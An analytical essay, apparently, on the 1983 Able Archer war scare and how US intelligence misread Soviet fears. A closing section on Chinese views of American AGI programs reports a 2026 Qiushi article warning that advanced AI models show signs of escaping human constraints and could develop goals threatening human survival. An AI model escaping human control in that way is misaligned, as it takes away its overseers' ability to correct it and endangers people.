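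Sources also give different starting dates for the exercise. An American after-action report gives November 7, Perroots gives November 3, and British intelligence gives November 2. Barrass explains most of the difference. The fictional war began on November 4, and NATO began to practice releasing nuclear weapons on November 7. November 2 was when the Soviet General Staff told some of its forces to raise their alert level, five days before the nuclear part began.

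### The Soviet response

Warsaw Pact forces had reacted to earlier Able Archer exercises by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at a few garrisons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the 1983 reaction "unparalleled in scale". Most of the public information about it comes from intercepted Soviet communications.

| Soviet step | Dates | What is public |
|---|---|---|
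| Alert in East Germany | From the evening of November 2 | Fighter-bomber divisions staffed their command posts day and night and had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment |
| 30-minute readiness | During the alert | Crews of the armed aircraft stood ready around the clock and had assigned targets |
| Alert in Poland | November 2 to 11 | All units of the 4th Air Army took part, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" |
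| Movement of nuclear weapons | Not public | Helicopters carried weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them |
| Flight stand-down | November 4 to 10 | Units stopped all flights except those collecting intelligence |
| Intelligence flights | Around the exercise | More than 36 flights, some of them over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents seas |
| Telegrams to residencies | November 8 or 9 | The KGB and GRU asked for reports on American military activity and signs of an attack |

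The board thought Soviet commanders had suspended flights to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. It also reported that about a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures, but censors removed the rest of that passage, so it is unclear which units it covered. Some preparations had begun on October 20.

Several of these steps are strong evidence of serious preparation. Moving nuclear weapons out of storage was among the most reliable items on the KGB's own list of signs of an attack, and an American analyst with a similar list would have had good reason to worry.

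American intelligence saw none of the large-scale mobilization it expected before a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Marshal Akhromeyev, then first deputy chief of the General Staff, later said that there had been no general military alert. Some missile bases raised their readiness and practiced launches, but they never came near the readiness needed for war. Officers in the missile bunkers heard that the danger was higher because of the November 7 holiday, which Soviet planners considered a likely time for an attack.

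### Perroots leaves American forces as they were

On the morning of November 5, Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of the alert in East Germany. The State Department published his 1989 account in February 2021 in an *Editorial Note* to its official history of American foreign policy. In 2025 the department deleted the 15 pages without announcing it, and the National Security Archive put copies online. An official said the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

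The intercepted orders called for one armed squadron per regiment. Perroots calculated that if they applied across East Germany, at least 108 fighter-bombers were ready to "destroy first-line enemy targets". The aircraft were also supposed to carry pods for jamming enemy radar. One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave the pods off because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before, and so was arming for war.

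General Billy Minter, who commanded the US Air Forces in Europe, asked Perroots whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots said they should watch closely, but that the evidence did not justify a higher alert. He thought the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter did not raise the alert, and within days the Soviet units returned to normal.

Perroots did not see the intercept about the 4th Air Army in Poland, which mentioned nuclear weapons, until December. American analysts missed the flight stand-down for most of a week because it ran into a weekend and then the holiday, when they expected little flying. Perroots also did not know about RYAN. He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known all this.

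If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet commanders who feared that the exercise was cover for an attack would have seen American aircraft being armed for combat while it was under way. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from the alert stage that NATO called State Orange, and American units were simulating that stage when Perroots gave his advice. After a real alert, each side could have responded to the other's precautions by taking more of its own.

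In 1989, two CIA officials commenting on Perroots's account found it paradoxical that he believed he had made the correct judgment for the wrong reasons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The week might have been more dangerous if US intelligence had known more about Soviet weapons but no more about Soviet fears. Perroots did not claim to know how close war had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all".

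### How afraid were Soviet leaders?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that Soviet officials were genuinely worried by Able Archer, though it found how deep the worry went "difficult to gauge". Jones thinks the risk of nuclear war through miscalculation may have been more frightening than anyone yet knows. Barrass and the historians Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Miles deny that the world came close to disaster. They think Soviet leaders never believed the exercise concealed an attack.

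The two groups agree on more than this suggests. The National Security Archive, where Jones directed declassification requests, agrees that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Miles agrees that tension was high and that Soviet forces raised their alert. Their main dispute is over what can be inferred from the alert about the beliefs of the people who ordered it.

The best evidence for high-level concern comes from Ustinov, the defense minister. On November 11, by which time the alert had ended, he told senior officers in Moscow that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". The board took him to be implying that American military activity had been serious enough to justify higher readiness. On November 19 he wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that NATO exercises were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" for aggression.

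These statements should be discounted somewhat. The *Pravda* article appeared days before the West German parliament voted on the new American missiles, when Moscow wanted Western Europeans to see NATO as reckless. Ustinov was also describing all of Autumn Forge, with 300,000 troops from Norway to Turkey, rather than the nuclear exercise at its end. The forces that alarmed him were apparently smaller than usual. In September, East Germany's defense minister, Heinz Hoffmann, had told his leader that the year's maneuvers would involve 250,000 troops, compared with 410,000 in earlier years.

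A February 1984 article in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, was confidential, so it is harder to explain as propaganda for Western readers. In it, Colonel Levadov analyzed Able Archer by name and wrote that in 1983 it had been difficult to tell NATO's training from preparation for large-scale aggression. He attributed this view to "Western military observers", which the National Security Archive thinks may have been cover for criticizing Soviet performance. He may also have been repeating what his minister had just said in print, which would have been safe for a colonel.

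Miles counters with documents from East German and Czechoslovak archives. An East German military report described the scenario in advance, including the chemical attack and NATO's use of nuclear weapons. It noted that the move to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on the autumn maneuvers and listed three ordinary aims: to practice consultation among governments, test the chain of command, and test the posts that would launch the missiles. Reports on the 1980 and 1981 exercises were just as matter-of-fact.

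These are good sources for what Soviet allies knew, but neither ally ordered the Soviet alert. The title of the East German report also names Wintex/Cimex 83, a separate NATO exercise. Miles argues that Warsaw Pact observers treated it and Able Archer as inseparable, and the report's contents support him, but the reassuring sentence may not have been about Able Archer. The Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, after it was clear that no attack had come.

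Politburo records also show no sign of a crisis. The Politburo held an emergency meeting on September 2 to discuss the airliner, but no comparable meeting about Able Archer is known. On November 15 it discussed candidates for the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. On November 24 it discussed the economy and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray across the border. Leaders who had just feared a surprise attack would probably not have relaxed the rules for air defense.

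Jones and the archive reply that Andropov governed from his hospital bed, so important conversations might have left no minutes. Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, recalled that Andropov remained fully engaged in defense matters while in the hospital. But a member of Andropov's security detail remembered no emergency visits, and Miles points out that most of the men who would have been called to the bedside, or who worked closely with them, later denied there had been a scare. Gorbachev, Andropov's protégé, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. This testimony makes a hidden crisis among the top leaders unlikely, though it does not establish what Ustinov and Ogarkov thought.

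### What the officers remembered

Former Soviet officers gave most of their interviews between 1990 and 2007. Both sides of the dispute quote the same men.

| Witness | Position | Memory of the period | View of an American attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Yesin | Headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Missile units on combat alert, senior commanders "nervous" | NATO was not really preparing one, but nobody could rule it out |
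| Andrian Danilevich | Senior strategist, General Staff | "Frightening situations" in 1983 | No sense of an immediate threat |
| Sergei Akhromeyev | First deputy chief, General Staff | Autumn Forge and Reforger were NATO's most dangerous exercises | No immediate threat, but the United States might start a war |
| Gelii Batenin | General Staff, worked for Akhromeyev | The tensest time since the Cuban crisis of 1962 | No personal fear of imminent war |
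| Vitalii Kataev | Defense adviser, party Central Committee | "A pre-wartime period", with staff on duty at night | No recorded view of Able Archer |

Yesin's testimony is the most useful because he helped run the SS-20 missile force during the exercise. He recalled that the Strategic Rocket Forces received news of it every six or eight hours, and he was confident that Ogarkov was in a protected command post during its climax. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. In the longer version published by the National Security Archive, Yesin adds, "although of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance". He still means that commanders did not expect an attack, but their remaining doubt explains why they went to a bunker.

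Akhromeyev is a less reliable witness. He told one interviewer that war had not seemed imminent, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had a report that in 1984 he called war imminent and compared Europe to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. Either he misremembered or the board's unnamed source was wrong. He also did not remember an exercise called Able Archer. The archive argues that many Soviet officers knew the whole series as Autumn Forge, so an interviewer who asked about Able Archer could get a misleading denial. The warning is fair, but it does not apply to Vladlen Smirnov, a Northern Fleet intelligence officer who remembered Able Archer and called it "just a typical exercise".

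Kataev's statement is the most alarming in the table, but he was describing the early 1980s in general, and part of his concern was the Pershing II missiles, which arrived only after Able Archer. Kornienko, who had asked his staff how to answer the KGB's paper on an American first strike, said twice that Able Archer never came to his attention. There could evidently be general fear among Soviet officials without a crisis over one exercise.

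Taken together, the interviews suggest that senior officers considered 1983 dangerous and took precautions against an attack that they thought unlikely. A simple calculation shows why the two attitudes fit together. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *L* the loss that higher readiness would prevent, and *C* the cost of a week on alert, then an alert is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that being caught unprepared would do 1,000 times as much harm as the alert. A commander should then order the alert whenever he puts the chance of an attack above 0.1 percent, so he can arm his aircraft even if he is almost certain that the exercise is only an exercise. The alert is therefore good evidence that Soviet commanders did not dismiss the danger, but weak evidence that they expected an attack.

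### Did RYAN set off the alert?

The order of events suggests that RYAN was not the immediate cause of the alert. Some preparations began on October 20, and the General Staff had its air units on alert by November 2. The KGB did not send its telegram to its residencies until November 8 or 9, so replies to it cannot have caused the alert.

The telegram is hard to verify. Gordievsky said that he saw it in London, could not remember which of the two days it came, and understood it to mean that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy has been found in any archive. KGB officers from the Washington embassy did not recall it, which Miles counts against Gordievsky's account. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the telegram as a circular to residencies in Western Europe, so officers in Washington might never have received it.

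The telegram reported a higher alert at American bases, which had tightened security after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut on October 23. If Moscow noticed the extra guards without connecting them to the bombing, it made the kind of mistake that the list of warning signs encouraged. According to Miles, Kramer thinks instead that KGB sources passed on rumors about the exercise and Gordievsky misinterpreted the reports. In either case, the telegram was a request for information, so Moscow had not yet concluded that an attack was coming. Gordievsky himself later said that the exercise was not a cause of urgent concern.

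Miles argues that most claims of a near-war in 1983 go back to Gordievsky, directly or indirectly. This is true of the telegram, but not of the military alert, which American listening posts detected in November 1983. Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert, as Perroots twice emphasized. The independence of the two pieces of evidence strengthens the case that parts of the Soviet state were worried that week, but nobody has shown a link between them.

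Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983, too immature for anyone to base a decision on. Only a month earlier, Kryuchkov had told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Until early 1985, KGB officials regularly called RYAN a "problem" to be solved rather than an operation.

He is persuasive about the central system that was supposed to combine and judge the signs, but less so about RYAN as a whole, because residencies were already sending reports. An unfinished system could also be more dangerous than a finished one, since leaders might receive raw reports before anyone had learned how to weigh them.

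The KGB's London residency sent some alarming reports in the summer of 1983, and Gordievsky later thought they might have added to Moscow's fear of a first strike. The best-documented cases of officers turning newspaper stories into urgent cables, though, date from March 1984. Those cables help explain why the fear lasted through that winter, but they came too late to explain what Soviet pilots did in November.

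The alert has more likely causes within the armed forces. In January 1983 the Soviet military had added a new readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress. In October it told air units to arm aircraft with nuclear weapons faster, within 25 minutes for one weapon and 40 minutes for two. Soviet war plans had long assumed that NATO might use a large exercise as cover for an attack, and Soviet forces planned to do the same. Under those plans, an exercise with new procedures, held over a national holiday while the leader was in hospital, would have justified a higher alert even without input from the KGB.

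Miles suggests that commanders may also have acted partly to show NATO that they were ready. This fits poorly with some of the evidence. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, many of the steps were supposed to be secret, and the Americans discovered the extent of the alert in Poland only weeks later. The CIA officials who answered Perroots raised a different possibility in the *Editorial Note*, though there is little public evidence for it. Andropov may have promised the military more money and better readiness in return for its support in becoming general secretary, and the KGB may have encouraged a sense of threat to help him. If so, the KGB influenced the alert through Soviet politics rather than through reports of parked cars and blood drives.

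### Was a preemptive strike near?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that at least some Soviet forces appeared to be "preparing to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike. The visible preparations for the two are much the same, because a commander must arm his aircraft and assign targets whether he plans to strike first or to hit back after an attack.

Soviet forces practiced preemption again that year. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled an exercise, Zapad 83, in which Soviet forces learned that enemy leaders had decided to launch a surprise attack and struck first to disrupt it. A CIA study from the mid-1980s, which the National Security Archive first published in November 2025, describes the same preference for striking first. But the CIA analysts did not know how much the war scare reflected a real fear of imminent nuclear war.

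Soviet doctrine covered what officers should do once they knew an attack was coming, and in November 1983 they apparently had a way to check. Batenin said that the General Staff listened to the signal NATO sent every hour to test its circuits for releasing nuclear weapons, and believed it would recognize a real order. Kryuchkov said much the same about the KGB. Moscow also asked Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no sign of preparations for war. His answer gave Moscow a reason for calm, even if it had feared an attack. Rupp later claimed that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but Barrass takes this with "a good pinch of salt".

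Barrass argues that Soviet planners expected an American first strike to begin with Pershing II missiles, none of which were operational until December. This helps explain why the General Staff was calmer than the KGB. Soviet officials could still have feared a surprise attack, because missiles from American submarines already gave Moscow little warning.

Sources also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says the Warsaw Pact lifted it on November 9, just as the exercise scenario moved to nuclear use, which would have been a strange moment for frightened commanders to relax. But he also dates the simulated nuclear use to November 7–11, and according to American records the flight stand-down lasted until November 10 and the alert in Poland until November 11. This argument is therefore weaker than the rest of his case.

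A preemptive strike requires much more certainty than an alert. Let *B* be what the Soviet Union would save by striking first if an attack really were coming, and *W* what it would lose by starting a nuclear war that nobody else had planned. Striking first makes sense, even on the coldest calculation, only when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *B*)

*B* is limited because even the side that strikes first suffers terrible retaliation. If *W* is four times *B*, again an invented ratio, a leader would have to put the chance of an attack above 80 percent to justify striking first. None of the officers who spoke later remembered a belief in an attack anywhere near that strong. Yesin said that his missile forces "didn't have to get close to the launch". The political leadership would have had to decide on a preemptive strike, and there is no evidence that it did.

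Torigian distinguishes between the "kindling" present in 1983 and the strength of the "match". Able Archer was a weak match, because the Soviets knew the script and had seen similar exercises before. The remaining danger was that a stronger one could have followed that week. If Minter had put American aircraft on a real alert, if a loaded Soviet fighter-bomber had crashed, or if the Oko satellites had reported another mass launch, Soviet commanders would have had to interpret the event with nuclear weapons already out of storage and their leader in hospital.

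Historians cannot put a number on that risk. *Able Archer* (Fraise et al., 2023) reviews the arguments for and against a close call. The evidence is thinnest below the Politburo, where accidents and misreadings would have started, and the Soviet military's records of the alert are still closed. Jones hopes more releases will reveal a greater danger. Barrass, who studied the subject as a member of the Joint Intelligence Committee, doubts the censored passages of the American report conceal anything important, and says the most comprehensive British study would not help Jones's case.

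## How Washington misread the fear, and how it faded

American analysts took six months to agree on what the Soviet alert during Able Archer had meant. In May and again in August 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. Both papers were Special National Intelligence Estimates, in which the director of central intelligence gives the agencies' joint view of an urgent subject. The analysts were probably right that the Politburo did not expect an attack within weeks. But they were much more confident than their knowledge of the Kremlin justified, and they dismissed as propaganda a fear that some Soviet officials really felt.

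### The grounds for skepticism

Moscow had an obvious motive to sound frightened, because it wanted West European voters to turn against NATO's new missiles. In a December 1983 paper in Jones's collection, the CIA concluded that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" to stop the missiles and divide the alliance. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate confrontation. According to the *Editorial Note*, he thought they were very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead.

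Britain, which had Gordievsky's reports, was more worried. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the British ambassador raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence officer gave Eagleburger a skeptical account designed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the scare to delay the missiles and make Reagan soften his language.

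The National Intelligence Council's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* (1984) describes a meeting that April about unusual Soviet military activity. The officer in charge offered four explanations, none of which was fear of an American attack. The activities might each have a separate purpose, or Moscow might have enlarged them to intimidate the West. Moscow might also be getting Washington used to high activity before a surprise move, or the Soviet military might be acting with little political control. One participant argued strongly that American rhetoric and exercises had alarmed Soviet leaders, but most thought Moscow's use of the war scare was "almost entirely manipulative".

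By May the analysts were considering more explanations. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), they considered whether American weapons programs and exercises had raised Soviet concerns. They called a genuine worry about attack "conceivable" but still saw "a very low probability" that the top leaders were seriously worried about an imminent nuclear war.

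Their main evidence was that the Soviet armed forces as a whole had not gone to combat readiness. The analysts argued that by alerting only selected air units in November, Moscow had shown it did not think a NATO attack was possible at that time. Soviet diplomats had shown no fear in their private messages, and Moscow had taken no action in March when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. The large exercises of that spring proved little, because Soviet planners typically scheduled them months or years in advance.

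Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, was the main author of the May estimate and still defended it decades later. He said the CIA had many Soviet "military cook books", so it could "judge confidently" whether Moscow was preparing for a real confrontation or "just rattling their pots and pans". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) agrees, arguing that a government expecting nuclear war would hardly have put so few of its forces on alert.

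This argument works only if a frightened Soviet Union would have mobilized on a large scale and American intelligence would have noticed. The board gave reasons to doubt both. The United States had not seen a forcewide Soviet alert since the Second World War, even during the Cuban missile crisis, so the lack of one in 1983 was weak evidence of calm. When analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they had apparently assumed it was unchanged. Some intelligence officials also told the board that Soviet commanders might have deliberately kept their precautions small to avoid raising tensions.

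The analysts' diplomatic evidence, that Soviet officials had shown no fear in private, holds up somewhat better. Jones says Andropov's warnings to Harriman contradict it, but Andropov gave those warnings in June 1983, and the analysts were describing only the six months before May 1984.

The analysts wrote that they were "confident", but near the end of the estimate they admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, Kremlin politics, and how Moscow had interpreted American exercises. Nobody had compared the movements of the two sides in detail. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, General Edward Atkeson had recommended in March that the National Security Agency be asked to reexamine whether the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was what one would expect from a government anticipating a first strike. The analysts still had no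 such study two months later, when they wrote the estimate.

### Casey's list of warning signs

On June 19, 1984, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. His warning staff had collected reports of delayed troop rotations, longer military service, civil defense campaigns and factories moving from civilian to military production. Casey argued that these measures, unlike bluster, were expensive, and that their cost added "a dimension of genuineness" to the Soviet expressions of concern.

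Casey's test is good because a government that only wants to look frightened has little reason to disrupt its own economy. But disruptive preparations can also come from a long-term worry about falling behind. The May estimate had already acknowledged that Soviet leaders had this worry.

In *CIA Study of Indicators of Increased Soviet Aggressiveness*, Kelly and Montgomery, two senior State Department officials, told Secretary of State George Shultz that in compiling the list the CIA had taken reports out of context, mixed weak signs with important ones, and ignored evidence against its thesis. The KGB's own catalog of indicators had similar faults. Kelly and Montgomery warned that such lists would make it harder to recognize "something truly ominous". Shultz agreed and asked for a letter to Casey setting out the department's concerns.

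One disputed sign was the army's failure to lend its trucks for the harvest. Kelly and Montgomery said this had happened in a single Soviet republic, probably for economic reasons. The board described it as a decision the Politburo had last made before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Two CIA officials, in comments printed in the *Editorial Note*, said it was apparently the only such case since the Second World War. Because the three accounts differ on its scope and history, the sign is weak evidence.

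Jones recounts that the day after Casey sent his memo, Ermarth and a colleague gave him talking points for retreating from it. They suggested he say he had not meant to imply any immediate danger. The August estimate then restored the May judgment in almost the same words. It focused on how Moscow might try to influence the American election in November, and attributed most of the unusual military activity to long-standing plans. It also acknowledged that American warning methods were designed to detect a war at most one or two months away, and expressed less confidence in longer-range warning.

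### Overconfidence and mirror-imaging

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed with many of the conclusions in the two estimates, but objected more to how the analysts had reached them. It said they had defended one strong interpretation by "explaining away facts inconsistent with it" and had never told policymakers what might happen if that interpretation was wrong. The board noted that both estimates, especially the first, contained alternative scenarios, but the analysts had dismissed these too firmly.

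The board also warned against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as you do. Americans knew they were not going to start a nuclear war, and could easily assume that Soviet leaders knew it too. McFarlane told the board he had found it hard to believe the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The Defense Department and the CIA had made a similar admission in a joint study of the nuclear balance from November 1983, which Jones published. They wrote that they had implicitly assumed "that Soviet assessments are similar to our own", and that they did not know what would convince Moscow a strike was imminent.

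Later evidence weakened the propaganda theory without settling the dispute. In July 1985 American analysts strongly doubted that Moscow had meant its secret intelligence directives to reach the West, and directives meant to stay secret would have been of little use as propaganda. A December 1987 estimate still held that the top Soviet leaders as a whole had not seen a surprise attack as a serious prospect. In 1988 the agencies accepted that concern among Soviet political leaders was behind RYAN, but only in an annex that few policymakers could read.

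Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1984, later called the downplaying of Soviet fears a major intelligence failure. In The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, Ermarth replies that hindsight bias makes it easy to second-guess the CIA. This is a fair answer to critics who rely on what Gordievsky revealed after his escape in 1985, as the board partly did. It is a weaker answer to the charge of overconfidence, because the analysts listed the gaps in their own knowledge when they made their assessment.

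The disagreement about Soviet beliefs is also smaller than it sounds. Gates concluded, in a passage Jones quotes, that Soviet leaders may not have believed in November 1983 that an attack was imminent, but they did seem to think the situation was very dangerous.

### Two weights for each explanation

As a remedy, the board proposed that analysts describe each major explanation in full and give it two weights, the probability that it is correct and the harm to the United States from wrongly rejecting it. The board suggested three explanations for the events of 1983 and 1984 but did not assign them numbers. The numbers in this table are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

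| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to stop the missiles and divide NATO | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| A power struggle in which factions exaggerated the threat | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 10% | 100 | 10 |

If Washington wrongly rejected the first explanation, it might make needless concessions. If it wrongly rejected the third, genuine fear, it might hold a provocative exercise or move forces in a way that set off the Soviet warning system. Genuine fear is the least likely explanation in the table but deserves the most attention, and would until its probability fell to about 1.3 percent, if the other two kept their proportions. An analyst could therefore agree with Ermarth that the probability was very low and still urge caution.

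A government can't decide what to do from the products alone, because each response has its own drawbacks. Perroots suggested moving the annual exercise away from the Soviet holiday on November 7, which would have been a very small concession for NATO. Withdrawing the new missiles would have been a large one, and if the scare was propaganda, it would have given Moscow what it wanted.

The same arithmetic can also justify worst-case assessment. Suppose the KGB puts the chance of an American attack at 1 in 1,000 and the harm of wrongly dismissing it at 1 million units, which gives an expected harm of 1,000 units. If the KGB responds only by collecting more intelligence, a false alarm might do 10 units of harm, so the search looks well justified. Now suppose someone raises the harm of a missed attack to 1 billion units. The expected harm is then 1,000 units even if the chance of an attack is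 one in a million, and officers abroad could not realistically collect enough reassuring evidence to change the decision.

The remedy is to consider, for each possible response, how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. A 1 in 1,000 chance of attack can justify a search for evidence, but it is far too low to justify a preemptive strike.

Washington's problem in 1984 was easier than Moscow's. Most of the precautions suited to a frightened Soviet Union were acts of restraint, which would have done little damage if the Soviets were not actually afraid. Moscow's precautions against an American attack included arming aircraft, which could frighten the Americans. A government using the board's method therefore has to estimate the probability of a danger from the evidence alone, without raising that estimate just because the possible harm is so large.

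### Soviet preparations continue in 1984

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018), Soviet fears eased after the autumn of 1983. Military and intelligence activity increased in the following months, so the easing was not immediate. In January 1984 Kryuchkov told a KGB conference that the threat of nuclear war had reached "dangerous proportions". In March and April, according to the board, Soviet forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that American intelligence had ever detected. The naval part involved more than 148 surface ships and probably close to 50 submarines. About 23 missile submarines dispersed at one stage, and crews launched 33 missiles during the rocket force and naval exercises.

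The preparations also reached civilians. An East German ammunition plant began working around the clock in April and more than doubled its output. In May the Polish authorities called up women in several cities for a short exercise, in some cases taking both parents of young children. Soviet civil defense volunteers knocked on apartment doors to explain what to do when the sirens sounded. In June at least 60,000 Soviet troops took part in an exercise in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, the largest the Soviet Union had ever held in Eastern Europe without its allies.

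According to the National Intelligence Council's record, participants in the April warning meeting considered the word "unprecedented" meaningless, because Soviet exercises grew in size and complexity as Soviet forces became more capable. This is a good explanation for large naval maneuvers but a weaker one for calling up the parents of small children, which was unpopular and would have impressed few voters in West Germany. However, some of the reports come from sources whose names remain secret, and even accurate reports of preparation for war don't show that leaders thought it was near.

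### Reagan's change of tone

Reagan took the possibility of Soviet fear more seriously than his analysts did. On November 18, 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. On June 14, while considering a meeting with Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". Casey sent his memo five days later, so it cannot have given Reagan the idea. When Reagan read the memo, he reportedly called the events "really scary".

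It is much less certain that the war scare changed Reagan's policy. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* traces the administration's approach back to a directive Reagan signed in January 1983, which set a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow, including arms control. In a 1988 interview summarized in the *Editorial Note*, McFarlane said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. McFarlane called the January 1984 speech a natural step in that plan, and denied that Gordievsky's reporting or the war scare had caused the change.

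McFarlane remembered it differently in 2009, when he said that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from November 8 to 14, 1983. That is hard to believe, because American intelligence had not yet pieced the reaction together, and the board found no mention of it in the president's daily intelligence briefings from the period. The 1988 account fits the dates better. Reagan had already decided to negotiate, and his diary suggests that the thought that Soviet leaders were frightened made him more eager to meet them in person.

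Soviet leaders did not respond quickly to the softer tone. The large exercises and call-ups came in the months after the January speech, and when Reagan sent a personal emissary to Moscow with a message for Chernenko, the Kremlin refused to see him.

### Why the alarm declined

By the middle of 1984, KGB officers returning to London from Moscow had the impression that their superiors were worrying less about a surprise attack and more about an American technological breakthrough. By the end of the year, scientific and technical intelligence had equal standing with RYAN. In January 1985, the acting head of the London residency tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend at headquarters, who dismissed it with "a strong Russian expletive". The acting head was evidently Gordievsky, which means that much of this account comes from the same witness as the account of how the alarm grew.

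The board offered several reasons for the decline, mostly tentatively. It wrote that certain events "may have" prompted Soviet leaders to reconsider.

| Suggested cause | Established facts | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The attack did not come | No attack took place | Soviet leaders concluded that the danger had been smaller than they thought |
| RYAN found no firm evidence | The public record contains no such finding | The board wrote "we presume" |
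| Soviet pressure failed | NATO deployed its missiles and the American buildup went on | This led the Politburo to reconsider its policy |
| Reagan seemed likely to win again | He was reelected in November 1984 | Soviet leaders decided that they had to deal with him |
| Suspicious leaders departed | Andropov, Ustinov and Chernenko died, and Ogarkov lost his post | Their successors feared an attack less |

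The first reason is the most natural, but it is hard to test. A government that expects an attack any month must eventually notice that none has come, though it can also credit its own vigilance for that. The leadership did change, but the effect on the fear is uncertain. Ogarkov's successor as chief of the General Staff was Akhromeyev, who had reportedly called war "imminent" that same year. Gorbachev is a better example of a new leader who may have eased the fear. He said little about the danger of war in a speech at Smolensk in June 1984, although the occasion invited it, but the board called its evidence about his views at that time "very slim".

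The Soviet return to arms talks shows a change of policy more clearly than a change of belief. Andropov had reportedly ordered his negotiators out of Geneva until the new missiles were gone. In late November 1984 Chernenko dropped that condition and agreed to resume talks in January 1985. In a March 1985 estimate, the CIA expected Moscow to use the talks to get American weapons programs canceled and to divide NATO. It thought Soviet leaders had less hope for public campaigns after failing to block the missiles. On that reading, they negotiated because pressure had failed, whether or not they still feared an attack. Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985 and met Reagan that November, and public warnings of a surprise attack gradually stopped.

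The Soviet armed forces kept preparing for a surprise attack. In 1985 they moved the rocket forces' alternate command post from Smolensk east to Orenburg, out of range of the Pershing II missiles. In 1986 and 1987 they held five exercises to test whether mobile missile units could respond to such an attack. These were sensible ways to make the arsenal less vulnerable, and they reduced the pressure to launch early in a crisis.

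RYAN continued too, with less urgency. In 1989 KGB headquarters still processed RYAN reports in a special situation room, and large KGB stations such as the one in Washington still had to staff RYAN sections. KGB officers living abroad under false identities had become major contributors, along with the counterintelligence service.

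## What Chinese officials and analysts say about American AGI programs

Historians of RYAN can check Soviet public statements against some of the secret orders, but China's intelligence estimates of American AI are still secret. The evidence on Chinese views therefore consists of speeches, official journals, state media and scholarly work. These sources are an imperfect guide to what a government believes, as the long dispute over Soviet statements in 1983 shows.

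In prominent public texts from the second half of 2026, Chinese officials accuse unnamed countries, clearly including the United States, of using technology policy to hold others back, but they do not accuse Washington of planning an attack. Their most serious warnings about advanced AI are about systems that escape human control, whoever builds them.

These texts come from the Communist Party's theory journal, civilian agencies, the Ministry of State Security and state media. The People's Liberation Army has its own newspapers and research academy, whose writers have more reason to discuss American war plans, so the lack of such discussion in these texts is weak evidence about what Chinese officers think.

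### Official texts from September to November 2026

The starkest warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The article lists this among the cross-border risks that no country can manage alone.

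In this passage the danger is AI itself. Qing Yuan does not suggest that an American company or the American government would use such a system against China, and never uses the Chinese term for AGI. Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). The extract includes the warning about human survival, so the editors evidently did not consider that warning a mistake.

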